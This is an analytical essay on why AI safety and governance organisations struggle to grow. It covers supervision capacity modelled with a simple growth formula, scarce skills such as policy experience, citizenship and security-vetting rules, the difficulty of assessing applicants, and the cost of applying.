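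Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are scarce too, according to the unpublished data and interviews that Zurek draws on. Employers usually want someone both experienced and committed to AI safety, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the commitment.

Such a vacancy can hold up the hiring of researchers. Suppose a senior researcher spends 24 hours a week on her own research, ten on budgets, contracts and recruitment, and six on supervising newcomers. If each newcomer needs three hours of her time, she can supervise two. If a head of operations takes over three hours of her administration, she can supervise a third. Doing the same for ten senior researchers would take about 30 hours a week, so one operations hire could make room for ten newcomers without reducing anyone's research time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because new staff also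 create administration.

### How the number of places grows

Newcomers eventually become supervisors, so the shortage can shrink. A simple model illustrates how long this might take, but its numbers do not come from data on the field.

Let *S* be the number of supervisors at the start of a two-year period, and *k* the number of newcomers each of them trains during it. Let *a* be the share of supervisors who leave during the period, and *p* the share of newcomers who become supervisors by the end. (In the earlier hiring formula, *a* and *p* stood for applicants and posts.) Then:

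next supervisors = *S*(1 − *a* + *pk*)

Suppose 20 supervisors each train two newcomers, filling 40 places. If a fifth of the supervisors leave and half of the newcomers become supervisors, there will be 36 supervisors by the end of the period (16 original and 20 new), 1.8 times as many as before.

Suppose that 400 suitable people apply for the 40 places in each period, and that those who are unsuccessful go elsewhere. One in ten gets a place. If a recruitment campaign doubles the number of applicants to 800 but the number of places stays the same, one in twenty gets a place, and the only immediate result is 400 more rejections.

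The number of places then grows from 40 to 72, 130, 233 and 420, passing 400 after four periods, or eight years. If only a quarter of newcomers become supervisors, it grows 1.3-fold per period and takes nine periods, or 18 years, to pass 400.

Growth of 1.8-fold in two years is about 34% a year, close to the trend of roughly 30% that McAleese fitted to his staff numbers. The more optimistic version of the model is therefore not absurd, though the match does not show what has limited the field's growth.

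Two years is an optimistic estimate of how long it takes to become a supervisor. If newcomers need four years, each two-year period's new supervisors come from the intake before last. With the other numbers unchanged, the steady growth factor per period, *g*, satisfies *g*² = 0.8*g* + 1, which gives *g* ≈ 1.48. If the field has already been growing at that rate, places pass 400 after twelve years rather than eight.

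Places also take longer to catch up with applicants if the number of applicants keeps growing. The table again assumes two-year training and shows how many years this takes, rounded up to a whole period.

| Share of newcomers who become supervisors | Applicants stay at 400 | Applicants grow 20% per period | Applicants grow 50% per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 years | 58 years | Never |
| 50% | 8 years | 12 years | 26 years |
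| 75% | 6 years | 8 years | 12 years |

Places catch up only if the number of supervisors grows faster than the number of applicants. Growth of 50% per period is about 22% a year, which is quite possible for a subject as prominent as AI. At that rate, rejection rates could stay high for decades, even if the field trained people steadily and well.

A better pool of applicants can still help by raising *p*. If 60% of newcomers become supervisors instead of 50%, there are 640 places after eight years rather than 420. The campaign that doubled the number of applicants might therefore be worthwhile if employers could pick out the 40 people among the 800 most likely to become good supervisors. Better-prepared recruits may also need less time from their supervisors, which would raise *k*.

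Keeping experienced staff has a similar effect. If 10% of supervisors leave each period rather than 20%, there are about 520 places after eight years.

The model can also be used for the marginal test. One extra supervisor at the start adds two places in the first period, 3.6 in the second, 6.5 in the third and 11.7 in the fourth, or nearly 24 in eight years. One extra applicant of the same quality adds none. This is the main reason to spend money on supervisors rather than on attracting more people. But the calculation assumes that organisations can afford to employ all the newcomers and have useful work for them. If they can fund only a fixed number of posts, extra supervisors soon stop adding places, just as the fourth supervisor at the hypothetical institute added only one.

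### Could each supervisor take more people?

The obvious objection is that organisations can change *k*. If each supervisor trained three newcomers instead of two, there would be 60 places immediately. If half of the newcomers still became supervisors, there would be more than 400 places after six years.

Some teams have grown faster than the model allows. Longview more than doubled its team of grantmakers in a year, and Zurek reports that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Tripling meant adding two newcomers for every existing member, which the team did in one year rather than two years. Zurek also notes that grantmaking jobs often go to quite junior people, so these teams may still have had to train their new hires. But small teams can grow at rates that larger ones could not sustain, and nobody has published a comparison of the quality of these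 teams' grants before and after they grew.

A supervisor with three trainees gives each of them less attention, so a smaller share may become supervisors themselves. With three newcomers per supervisor, growth stays at 1.8-fold only if at least a third of them go on to supervise. If the share falls to a fifth, there are 60 places at first instead of 40, but growth drops to 1.4-fold, and after four years there are 118 places instead of 130. An overloaded institute could look more productive for several years before anyone noticed that it was training too few experienced people.

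Research managers are the best-documented way to give newcomers more support. In a post written to recruit more of them, MATS staff give an example in which each manager works with about six researchers, called scholars. Scholars estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done on average. Six gains of 18% add up to 108%, so a research manager would contribute about as much as one extra scholar. Daniel Filan, who makes this calculation in the post, thinks it plausible but not obvious that the numbers can be taken at face value. One former scholar commented that their own gain was more than 100%.

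These estimates measure how much scholars produce, not how much time their mentors save. Research managers raise *k* only if mentors agree to take more people. If mentors keep the same number, the scholars may do better work and be more likely to become supervisors later, but the number of places won't increase in the meantime.

Research managers also need managers. Senior research managers at MATS lead three or four research managers, according to the same post, so one might oversee support for 18 to 24 scholars. MATS's job notice *Senior Research Manager* (2026) calls for at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. The field would still need experienced people, though not necessarily experienced AI safety researchers.

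How much this helps depends on who can do the job. 80,000 Hours believes that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers, even if they aren't great researchers. If so, the field can recruit from a very large outside labour market and could relieve the shortage within a few years. The MATS staff think a research manager also needs relevant knowledge and research experience, and say that many research managers have advanced degrees in technical subjects. In that case, the field will often have to choose between gaining a research manager and gaining another researcher.

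The closest example to AI strategy research comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). Its *Open Position* advertises for a research manager to support affiliates who do conceptual research without a line manager. The research manager is their main source of regular support and needs enough prior exposure to the subject to discuss their work usefully, but not deep prior engagement. The notice is evidence that an employer thinks this arrangement is worth trying, but we can't judge from it whether affiliates do as well as they would under a senior researcher. People who can work this way may also have needed little supervision to begin with.

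Group teaching could also save time. Suppose that one of the three hours each newcomer needs covers the same material for everybody, such as how a bill becomes law or how companies train AI models. One supervisor can teach it to all the newcomers together. Each newcomer then needs only two hours of individual attention, so a supervisor with six hours to spare can take three people instead of two, unless they are the one teaching the class.

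The other two hours are harder to share, because a newcomer who drafts a policy memo needs someone to explain what is wrong with that memo. Cohen and Levinthal review psychological research suggesting that people learn to solve problems by practicing many times on related ones, and that brief exposure to knowledge is not enough. Group teaching can therefore replace a lot of supervision in the first few weeks, but much less once newcomers begin their own work.

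### AI tools and junior jobs

AI tools could reduce the need for supervision by answering routine questions and catching mistakes in drafts before a senior colleague reads them. But the MATS interviewees thought automation might raise the standard juniors must meet to contribute.

Their evidence comes from software engineering. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years and they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features. Senior engineers used these tools far more effectively than junior ones, because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the system how to correct it. Juniors often accepted the code uncritically, and someone then had to rewrite it. A tool used this way can easily take up more of a supervisor's time than it saves the junior.

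The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected four things to become more valuable: judgement about which research to pursue, strategic thinking, the ability to work with people, and skill in directing AI systems. 80,000 Hours likewise expects a growing need for experienced managers who can oversee AI output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

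If employers respond by hiring fewer juniors, they risk worsening the shortage of supervisors. In the model, a fifth of supervisors leave each period and half of newcomers become supervisors, so 20 supervisors must train eight newcomers per period to keep their numbers constant. An employer that trains fewer saves time now and can try to hire experienced people later, but this can't work for every employer at once.

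Policy research may not follow the same course as engineering. Junior policy researchers summarise bills, look for precedents and draft memos, and AI tools may take over much of that work. But while a programmer can find some faults in code by running it, a mistaken judgement about what a committee will accept may only become apparent in a meeting with its staff. Someone experienced has to catch such mistakes in advance, and juniors have traditionally gained that experience partly by doing the routine work. Governance employers could also have more reason than engineering teams to keep juniors, because so much of the job is dealing with people. MATS reports growing demand, especially in governance and policy, for people who manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action.

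These expectations are already a year old, and it is unclear how accurate earlier ones were. A commenter asked how well the predictions in an earlier MATS report, from 2024, had held up, and the respondent said MATS had not expressly assessed them. The respondent's impression was that the broad categories of worker still made sense, but that employers had begun to value research judgement more as they came to expect AI to do more of the routine experimental work.

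## The case that suitable people are scarce

Supervision would be a less serious limit if more newcomers could already work on their own. People who think the real shortage is of suitable applicants say that few can. Many applicants are clever and eager to help, but a job in AI governance often requires several things at once, and someone who lacks one of them may be of little use to the employer.

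Combining several requirements can leave very few candidates even when each requirement is fairly common. Suppose 1,000 people apply to work in a ministry's AI unit. A fifth have worked in government, a fifth understand AI well enough to advise on it, and half have the required citizenship. If these traits are independent of each other, 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20 people have all three. The ministry rejects the other 980, although 660 of them have one or two of the traits. In reality the traits are not independent, so the number could be higher or lower. Former officials are more likely to be citizens, which would raise it, but people who have spent years studying AI may be less likely to have worked in government, which would lower it.

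### From "talent gaps" to particular skills

80,000 Hours promoted the idea that important causes lack people more than money in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). By 2018 it had noticed that the term "talent gap" confused readers. It accepted part of the blame and published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which lists nine misconceptions.

Its main correction was that fields lack people with specific skills and rarely lack talent in general. Work on AI, for instance, was short of machine learning researchers who understood safety, operations staff who could run a small nonprofit, researchers who could do disentanglement, and people with enough policy expertise and career capital (skills, credentials, contacts and reputation) to hold influential government posts. The people in government also had to understand AI risk and be dedicated to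 reducing it.

The more specific the profile, the harder it is to find someone who fits, and even an extremely talented person can have the wrong skills for the job. 80,000 Hours therefore argued that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute. It estimated that a typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire would accept only 3 to 30%.

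Some organisations used "talent constrained" in a narrower sense, to mean that a person who could take an important job there would typically help the organisation more by taking it than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. This claim may be true, but it compares a recruit only with a donation, so a funder cannot use it to judge whether another supervisor would help more than either.

80,000 Hours also warned that shortages can end quickly. Some jobs that would have been hard to fill two years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not choose between the best. Evidence about which skills are scarce therefore goes out of date, and much of the evidence on AI governance is old or limited.

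### What employers wanted from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a few people who were hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Three years later, Zurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that his account was still by far the most comprehensive public one she could find.

All the teams Clarke spoke to wanted people who could develop policy. Demand was high because opportunities to get useful policies adopted had become more frequent. Supply was limited partly because few people can both judge whether a policy would do good overall and plan how a particular institution would carry it out. Someone who proposes a licence for training advanced AI systems, for example, has to consider whether it would reduce the risks or just drive developers abroad. They also have to know which agency could issue the licence, under what legal power and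 with what staff. A forecaster may be good at judging a policy's effects and a civil servant at planning how to carry it out, but the teams wanted one person who could do both.

Some of the employers thought junior researchers spent too much time learning who was doing what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up, and too little learning facts about how governments make policy.

The next evidence comes from 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a summary of answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. They had trouble finding four kinds of people:

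- potential chiefs of staff, who need to be good at building an organisation
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who already knew the field.

80,000 Hours does not say how many of the 38 worked on governance or how many named each profile. The survey also suggests that one to three years of policy experience would be plenty for someone entering AI policy, and that this could include legal work, building relationships, contributing to public consultations and a lot of reading. If that is right, the shortage is of people who both have spent a couple of years on policy and know about AI safety, rather than of people with some rare natural ability.

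BlueDot Impact interviewed more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, again without separating their answers. It used the answers to write sample profiles. The "policy lead" profile describes someone who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and has a record of turning technical research into clear memos. But BlueDot says these profiles are only illustrative, and a profile of the ideal candidate is weak evidence of whom employers would accept.

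The few people MATS interviewed about governance said that many technically strong candidates without government experience did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what regulatory mechanisms are available. They also said that social skills separated successful candidates from good analysts who struggled. Policy staff have to build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial victories and persist through frustrating procedures.

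Zurek gathered the skills mentioned in five posts into a list for governance as a whole:

- knowledge of political institutions
- the ability to work with people across the political spectrum
- clear communication with non-experts
- a sense of political timing and of a policy's net value
- a technical background applied to policy
- deep knowledge of one subject, such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry
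- careful reasoning under uncertainty
- the ability to carry out plans independently and to tight deadlines.

She points out that most jobs won't require all of these. Some newer, unpublished data she saw suggested a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

The sources agree that government experience is hard to find, but they are not fully independent. Zurek relies partly on Clarke, MATS and BlueDot, and the same employers may have taken part in more than one set of interviews. Only Clarke's sample consists entirely of people hiring for governance work, and it is small and three years old. None of the sources counts how many applicants had each skill, which is needed to measure scarcity.

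### Who may take the jobs

The law prevents many capable people from taking government jobs. The table below compares the rules given in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Careers* page, and 80,000 Hours' guide to US government work.

| Posts | Nationality | Place of work | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office, contract staff | EU citizenship | Brussels | Two official EU languages and an entry test |
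| AISI, non-technical | Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or certain other criteria | London or several other British cities | Security vetting for some posts |
| AISI, technical | Almost any, with visa sponsorship | The same | Security vetting for some posts |
| US government, most federal posts | US citizenship | Washington, or frequent travel there | Often a policy master's, law degree or relevant PhD for senior posts |

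AISI's hiring rules are stricter for the staff most likely to work on governance. It can sponsor a visa for a Brazilian engineer, but a Brazilian policy analyst would need indefinite leave to remain or some other way of meeting the civil service rules. AISI also pays technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of base salary.

Security vetting can add years to the wait. According to AISI's careers page, the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten. One AISI advertisement for a programme manager set a stricter requirement of five years for a middle level of clearance. American agencies generally give clearances only to citizens, according to Go Government, a guide to federal careers. However, many think tanks are open to foreigners, and some congressional offices consider permanent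 residents.

American jobs can also depend on a candidate's political history. 80,000 Hours warns that, for many roles, an association with one party, even a donation, effectively ties a person to that party.

The European Commission expected to hire about 40 contract staff to enforce the EU's AI Act in 2027, if the budget allowed. Their first contracts would last a year and could be extended to a total of six years. A fully qualified lawyer in Warsaw might still be reluctant to move her family to Brussels for a job guaranteed for only one year.

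Citizenship rules exclude some people, but they do not by themselves make suitable people scarce. The EU has hundreds of millions of citizens, and many thousands of them have worked in regulation. European citizens are scarce only among people who already know the field, which is how respondents to 80,000 Hours' survey described the shortage. The rules therefore matter much more if employers recruit from a small international community than from a country's whole civil service and legal profession.

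### Training for research and vacancies for other work

A related complaint is that the field trains the wrong people. Zurek argues that its entry programmes are mostly designed for researchers, though the field also needs managers, operations staff and people who understand politics. Fellowships give newcomers contacts and a way to show employers that they care about AI safety, but tend to select for research ability. Someone who would make a good head of operations may not get in, and then has to find a job through personal connections.

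Job advertisements provide some evidence for this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security vacancies from 80,000 Hours' job board, using the board's labels for the main skills in each. The board labelled 1,571 postings as needing research skills and 890 as needing policy skills, with 414 in both groups. There were therefore 1,157 research postings without a policy label, or about 1.3 for each policy posting.

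Training is weighted much more heavily towards technical research than job postings are. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Her best guess for governance fellowships is in the mid-hundreds each year. If that means about 500, there are four or five technical fellows for each governance fellow. The comparison with job postings is rough, because many vacancies never reach the job board and some postings cover several hires.

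Research training is still useful for many governance jobs. Nearly half of the policy postings also had the research label, while only 12% had the management label. Research was a main skill in 90% of policy postings at universities and 58% at nongovernmental organisations, but only 31% at public institutions. A research fellowship therefore seems to be reasonable preparation for working at a think tank, but less obviously so for working at a ministry.

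The complaint is more convincing for leadership jobs. Among 349 postings for directors, heads of department and similar roles, 52% had the management label, 34% the policy label and only 9% the research label. Zurek concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. However, the labels cover only the main skills, and a director may need to understand research without doing any. It may also be easier to teach a researcher to manage people than a manager to judge technical work. That would be a good reason for a team that tests AI models to promote researchers, but a weaker one for a lobbying group.

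These figures do not show that managers or policy staff are scarce, since an employer can advertise a job and receive fifty excellent applications.

### Where experience comes from

The main objection to the scarcity case is that people gain experience by holding jobs, so the current shortage of skills might result from a lack of junior posts in earlier years. If the field had created more junior posts in 2023, it would have more experienced staff in 2026.

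Some employers explicitly require experience. In 2026, USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, advertised a policy analyst job on the national security risks of foreign investment. Candidates needed at least a year of specialised experience at the next grade down, or equivalent experience elsewhere, and could not substitute education for it. The job was not in AI, but it shows that a capable graduate may be unable to qualify through study alone.

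MATS's interviewees doubted that people could learn policy work from reading alone. They recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they thought much more valuable than having trainees do policy projects in isolation. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey were more optimistic about what people can learn without a policy job, since they counted reading and responding to public consultations as policy experience. A newcomer could do both at home, but probably wouldn't gain the kind of experience that MATS's interviewees had in mind.

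People can learn most of the scarce skills outside AI governance, which weakens the objection. A chief of staff at a logistics company can learn to build an organisation, and someone working for a telecoms regulator can learn how officials draft and enforce rules. People learn Mandarin in many places. A lack of posts at AI governance institutes therefore cannot explain why people with these skills are hard to find.

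It is a better explanation for the shortage of independent researchers. People learn to choose and carry out research projects in AI governance mainly by doing so under someone who is good at it, and the field has few places to do that. The same explanation may also account for why few people have worked on AI policy inside government, since few governments had units for it until recently.

Even where the objection is correct, an employer who needs someone this month still faces a shortage of skills. The two explanations differ mainly on the remedy. If one to three years of experience is enough, junior posts created now would produce suitable candidates between 2027 and 2029. Political operators would take longer to develop. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy because reaching a senior position usually takes so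 long.

### Experienced people in other fields

A quicker remedy would be to recruit people who gained their experience elsewhere. In the ministry example, 100 of the 1,000 applicants are citizens who have worked in government, but only 20 of those understand AI. If a course taught half of the other 80 enough about AI, the number of suitable candidates would rise from 20 to 60. Getting the same 40 extra candidates from the 80 citizens who understand AI but have never worked in government would require at least 40 government placements, each lasting a year or more.

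How well this works depends on how much an official needs to learn about AI. Several of the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented people, or for those with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. BlueDot's course takes 30 hours. BlueDot, which has an interest in this being true, says employers will accept people with a strong record of similar work in other fields if they have thought seriously about AI risk.

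The European Commission has also widened its search. In December 2024 it wanted legal officers with at least three years' experience in EU digital legislation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). By 2026 it also accepted experience in competition or product safety law, and it required only two years from candidates with a master's degree. Candidates still had to understand the legal problems raised by AI.

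Zurek was more doubtful about recruiting field-builders from outside AI safety, writing that there were close to no pools of candidates there with field-building experience. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people existed but were hard to find, because they probably don't have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles and no community brings them together. Another commenter replied that the environmental movement had been building its own field for well over a century, and that labour, health and religious movements also had many experienced organisers, so perhaps employers were looking in the wrong places. Both explanations suggest that the shortage is at least partly due to difficulty finding people.

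Employers have other reasons to hesitate. A grantmaker in AI governance told Zurek that hiring experienced people from outside the community did not always work out, and that it was usually better to hire someone young and committed and give them time to learn. The grantmaker, who had also started young, thought advocacy experience was less valuable than people assume, because advocates get slow and weak feedback and often disagree strongly about which of their actions helped. Feedback may be that poor on whether a law reduces the risk from AI, but an advocate can see whether a clause made it into the bill, and someone who has gotten clauses into several bills probably knows things a beginner does not.

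Low pay can also make suitable people look scarcer than they are. BlueDot's interviewees mostly represented organisations with fewer than 50 staff, which could not match the salaries at large technology companies. Economists would normally ask whether such employers have a shortage or just offer too little. 80,000 Hours replied in 2018 that raising pay can be expensive, because existing staff will expect the same. Suppose an institute has ten employees on $50,000 and must offer $55,000 to attract an eleventh. If it raises everyone's salary to match, the hire adds $105,000 a year to its salary bill. Higher pay might still be worthwhile for an unfilled post that is holding up several others, such as head of operations.

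At least some experienced professionals from outside AI safety are willing to move into it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 who were making substantial efforts to do so. Most of them had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they were not a representative sample, and their willingness does not show that they were suitable.

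## The case that employers cannot tell whom to hire

Employers have to find out whether an experienced professional who wants to move into AI governance would be good at it. Some people in the field think suitable candidates are already applying, but that identifying them takes more resources than employers can spare. An employer that is unsure about every applicant may hire someone it already knows or leave the job unfilled.

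This view fits the hiring formula used earlier. Suppose an institute has money for ten posts, enough supervisors for nine newcomers and 40 suitable applicants, but feels confident about only four of them. It hires four, and better selection would let it hire up to nine. If it already felt confident about fifteen, better selection might change which nine it hired but would not let it hire a tenth. The view therefore explains a shortage of hires only if jobs stay empty even though suitable people have applied.

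### The argument from 2019

The argument got its name from an anonymous forum post, *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019). "EA" stands for effective altruism, and vetting means judging whether an applicant or project is good enough to hire or fund. The post is mainly about grantmakers who lack the time to judge new projects, but it starts from a general problem. Anyone who delegates work needs to know whether the other person can do it, even if both want the same outcome. Companies use hiring standards and performance reviews for this, while academics use prestige and rough measures of quality. The post argued that effective altruist organisations had far too few people to do this vetting. One funder told a rejected founder that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and so relied more on references.

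One commenter thought the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement was the scarcest resource, so adding junior assessors would help less than one might expect. If this is also true of hiring, vetting takes time from the same people who supervise newcomers. Another commenter doubted that assessors need to be experts, since venture capitalists often aren't leading experts on the businesses they back. Whether assessors need expertise probably depends on the job. A good recruiter can assess an events manager, but only someone who knows export controls can judge a memo about them.

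The post was partly a response to *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), whose pseudonymous author had applied for 20 positions in a year without an offer. The jobs involved work on the long-term future, movement building and grantmaking, and one was a project manager role for GovAI. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

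This does not show that the employers were wrong, since a brilliant medical student may be a mediocre project manager. The applicant also seems to have reached the final stage five times, which suggests that several employers recognised their ability but preferred someone else, as one would expect if there were more good candidates than jobs.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

An employer's account from the same week further supports the vetting argument. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, described how Open Philanthropy had hired five generalist researchers. Nearly everyone given a work trial evaluated the foundation's farm animal welfare programme, so this was not a hiring round for AI governance. But the foundation was a major funder of AI governance and was trying to assess the kind of open-ended research ability that AI strategy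 also requires.

Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and usually a three-month trial in person. Muehlhauser does not give the total number of applicants, but he does give these figures:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission | More than 100 |
| Performed best on the work tests | 58 |
| Received an invitation to the trial | 17 |
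| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Got a job | 5 (four after the trial, one without it) |

Even after all the tests, the foundation usually could not tell who would be a good fit until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that it could shorten this to less than four to six weeks for most late-stage candidates. The 12 trials took 36 months of candidates' work and produced four hires, or nine months per hire, not counting staff time.

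The work tests caused some of the trouble. Those borrowed from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years, seemed fair and reliable but did not resemble the job very closely. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was more like the job, but people who already knew certain ideas may have scored too highly on it.

Muehlhauser also attributed the difficulty to the work itself, much of which was so new to the foundation that it had few training materials and no finished examples to show people. He concluded that the foundation would have to define the work better before it could hire most of even the strongest applicants. Even if it had known exactly who was suitable, it could not have hired the hundred people with strong résumés. The hiring round is therefore evidence of both a vetting problem and a limited capacity to take on new staff.

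The foundation then recruited less openly. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky, its chief executive, called the recruitment a full-year effort. He said another round was under way, but the foundation had not advertised it and was not taking new applications. It expected to give trials to far fewer people. This was a reasonable response to the effort that selection took, but it left anyone the foundation had not already noticed with no way to apply.

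### One job and 670 applications

The 2026 study drew on 25 interviews, 18 with the experienced professionals mentioned at the end of the last section and seven with people who led AI safety organisations or worked in recruitment and talent development. It covers AI safety as a whole, its sample of professionals was not representative, and it does not separate those who had found a job from those still looking. It is therefore useful for examples of how employers hire, but not for estimating how common each practice is.

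One organisation had received 670 applications for one special projects job. Employers spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each CV. At those speeds, reading 670 applications would take between 5.6 and 56 hours, and 56 hours is about a week and a half of full-time work, before anyone has marked a test or held an interview.

Another employer said that its hiring rounds routinely produced at least 20 candidates who seemed qualified to go further. Suppose that 20 of the 670 applicants are suitable, and that a screen passes 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It then passes 81 people, of whom 16 are suitable and 65 are not. Only about one in five of those who pass is suitable, even though the screen classifies about nine in ten applicants correctly.

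An employer can improve the odds by adding hiring stages. The table assumes that each stage is as accurate as the first and that its errors are independent of the other stages' errors.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 650 | 3% |
| After one stage | 16 | 65 | 20% |
| After two stages | 13 | 6 or 7 | 66% |
| After three stages | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 94% |

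This helps explain why hiring takes so long. One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. They said a more senior job in another industry would have demanded less.

By the third stage, half of the suitable applicants have been eliminated. The employer may not mind, since it needs only one of the remaining ten. But the field loses something if the others give up, and for seven of the professionals in the study, carrying on no longer seemed sustainable.

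Some organisations said they would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and jobs did stay empty for months. The table does not explain these vacancies, because almost everyone left after its three stages is suitable. Either a shortage of suitable people or poor vetting could explain them. If only two of the 670 applicants were suitable, the employer would have about a 60% chance of choosing well after three stages. If 20 were suitable but each stage passed 60% of suitable people and 30% of the rest, only about one in five of those left after three stages would be suitable.

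Some evidence suggests that the tests are poor. One organisation in the study found that people with impressive operations experience on paper did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A recruiter had met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own résumés. AI tools have made such résumés easy to produce, so reading them more slowly may not help much. Eight interviewees described interviewers who were still learning to assess the kind of work they were hiring for, and one employer tested candidates on different skills from those in its job description. Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with job performance.

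Other employers think few of the hundreds of applicants are suitable. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* concludes that people are the bottleneck, rather than money or ideas. Settling the question would require tracking how rejected applicants did elsewhere, and nobody has published such a study for AI governance.

### Why a trusted colleague's word counts for so much

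Employers can find someone faster by asking a colleague. The mostly technical employers interviewed by MATS Research trusted a colleague's reference more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They thought ordinary academic references were almost useless because every professor describes their students as brilliant.

Take the 81 people who passed the first stage, one in five of whom is suitable. Suppose a professor would praise 95% of suitable students and 90% of the others. Praise from this professor raises the chance that a candidate is suitable from 20% to about 21%. Now suppose a trusted colleague would recommend 80% of suitable people and only 5% of the others. A recommendation from the colleague raises the chance to 80%, which is better than a second full stage of testing would achieve. (These percentages are illustrative.)

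The colleague has also already done the most time-consuming part of the assessment. Open Philanthropy had to work with people for about two months to judge them, and someone who shared an office with a candidate for three months has had at least that long.

Of the 58 applicants who did best on the foundation's work tests in 2018, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through unsolicited outreach to strangers. The foundation tried to grade the tests blind, so this does not prove favouritism. People in its networks may have been better suited to the work, or may have known the ideas that helped on its new test. Muehlhauser does not say what share of all applicants came from the networks, so it is impossible to tell how much better people from the networks did than other applicants.

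Relying on references is hardest on people whose colleagues the employer doesn't know. A deputy director in a transport ministry may have an excellent reference from her permanent secretary, but an AI governance institute doesn't know how freely the permanent secretary gives praise, so it will probably treat the reference like the professor's. Three organisations in the 2026 study admitted having trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field.

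Former officials may also face prejudice. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in American government, said in a comment on the study that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to work in AI. She replied that public health staff constantly have to design responses to new problems with too little information. This prejudice would be odd for governance employers to share, since they report having much trouble finding people with government experience.

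Other mid-career entrants can fail a screen without knowing what it was testing. Five people on the hiring side of the study described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that in practice measured familiarity with the community. These questions are a poor test of whether someone takes the risks from AI seriously, because a person can care a great deal and never have been to a conference. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. A career changer commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) made a similar complaint, having watched talented professionals spend months learning and networking just to get started.

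There is less evidence about people outside the US, the UK and the EU, whom nobody seems to have counted separately. But they are less likely to have worked with anyone a London or Washington employer knows, and some work tests require candidates to attend in person for several days. Someone in Nairobi may need a visa and a week's leave to take the test. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants, and 30% of those who did best on its tests, would have needed a visa to work in the United States. The foundation found visas fairly difficult to obtain in 2018 but had made progress by the following spring.

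### What applying costs

The unsuccessful applicant of 2019 listed the hours spent on each application, which total about 300, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work, not counting time spent finding jobs or researching visas. The longest application took 50 hours and was for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, which rejected the applicant after a second work test. The applicant received payment in only four of the 20 application processes.

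Others who commented on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had spent less time. One had spent about 100 hours on specific applications during 2018, and won a place on the same research programme after about 30 of those hours. This person had the time because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents if necessary. Another commenter noted that scientists looking for professorships may send more than 50 applications and easily spend over 100 hours on them, so the problem is not unique to this field.

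An employer can waste less of applicants' time by asking for little at first. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), written by an applicant, suggests starting with short forms and saving longer tasks for later stages. If the first stage eliminates 90% of applicants, a four-hour questionnaire wastes a great deal of time. The 2026 study calculates that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they use 2,000 hours in total, only four of which are spent by the person who gets the job. Even if 90% of the applications were machine-written and took no effort, the rest would still take 200 hours.

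It may still be worthwhile for an individual to apply. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for its AI safety research fellowship, which estimates the value of an application as:

*P*(*F* + *I* − *A*) + *N* − *C*

*P* is the chance of acceptance, *F* the financial value of the fellowship, *I* its intangible value (contacts, training and the good the fellow does), and *A* the value of what the applicant would otherwise do. *N* is the value of what the applicant learns from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and *C* is the cost of the hours spent on the application.

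One of its examples is an undergraduate who has a 2% chance of getting a fellowship and would otherwise earn £3,000. She values the fellowship at £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other benefits, which is £12,500 more than her alternative. Applying takes four hours, and she values her time at £20 an hour. Her expected gain from applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180, so she should apply, even if her chance is only 0.6%.

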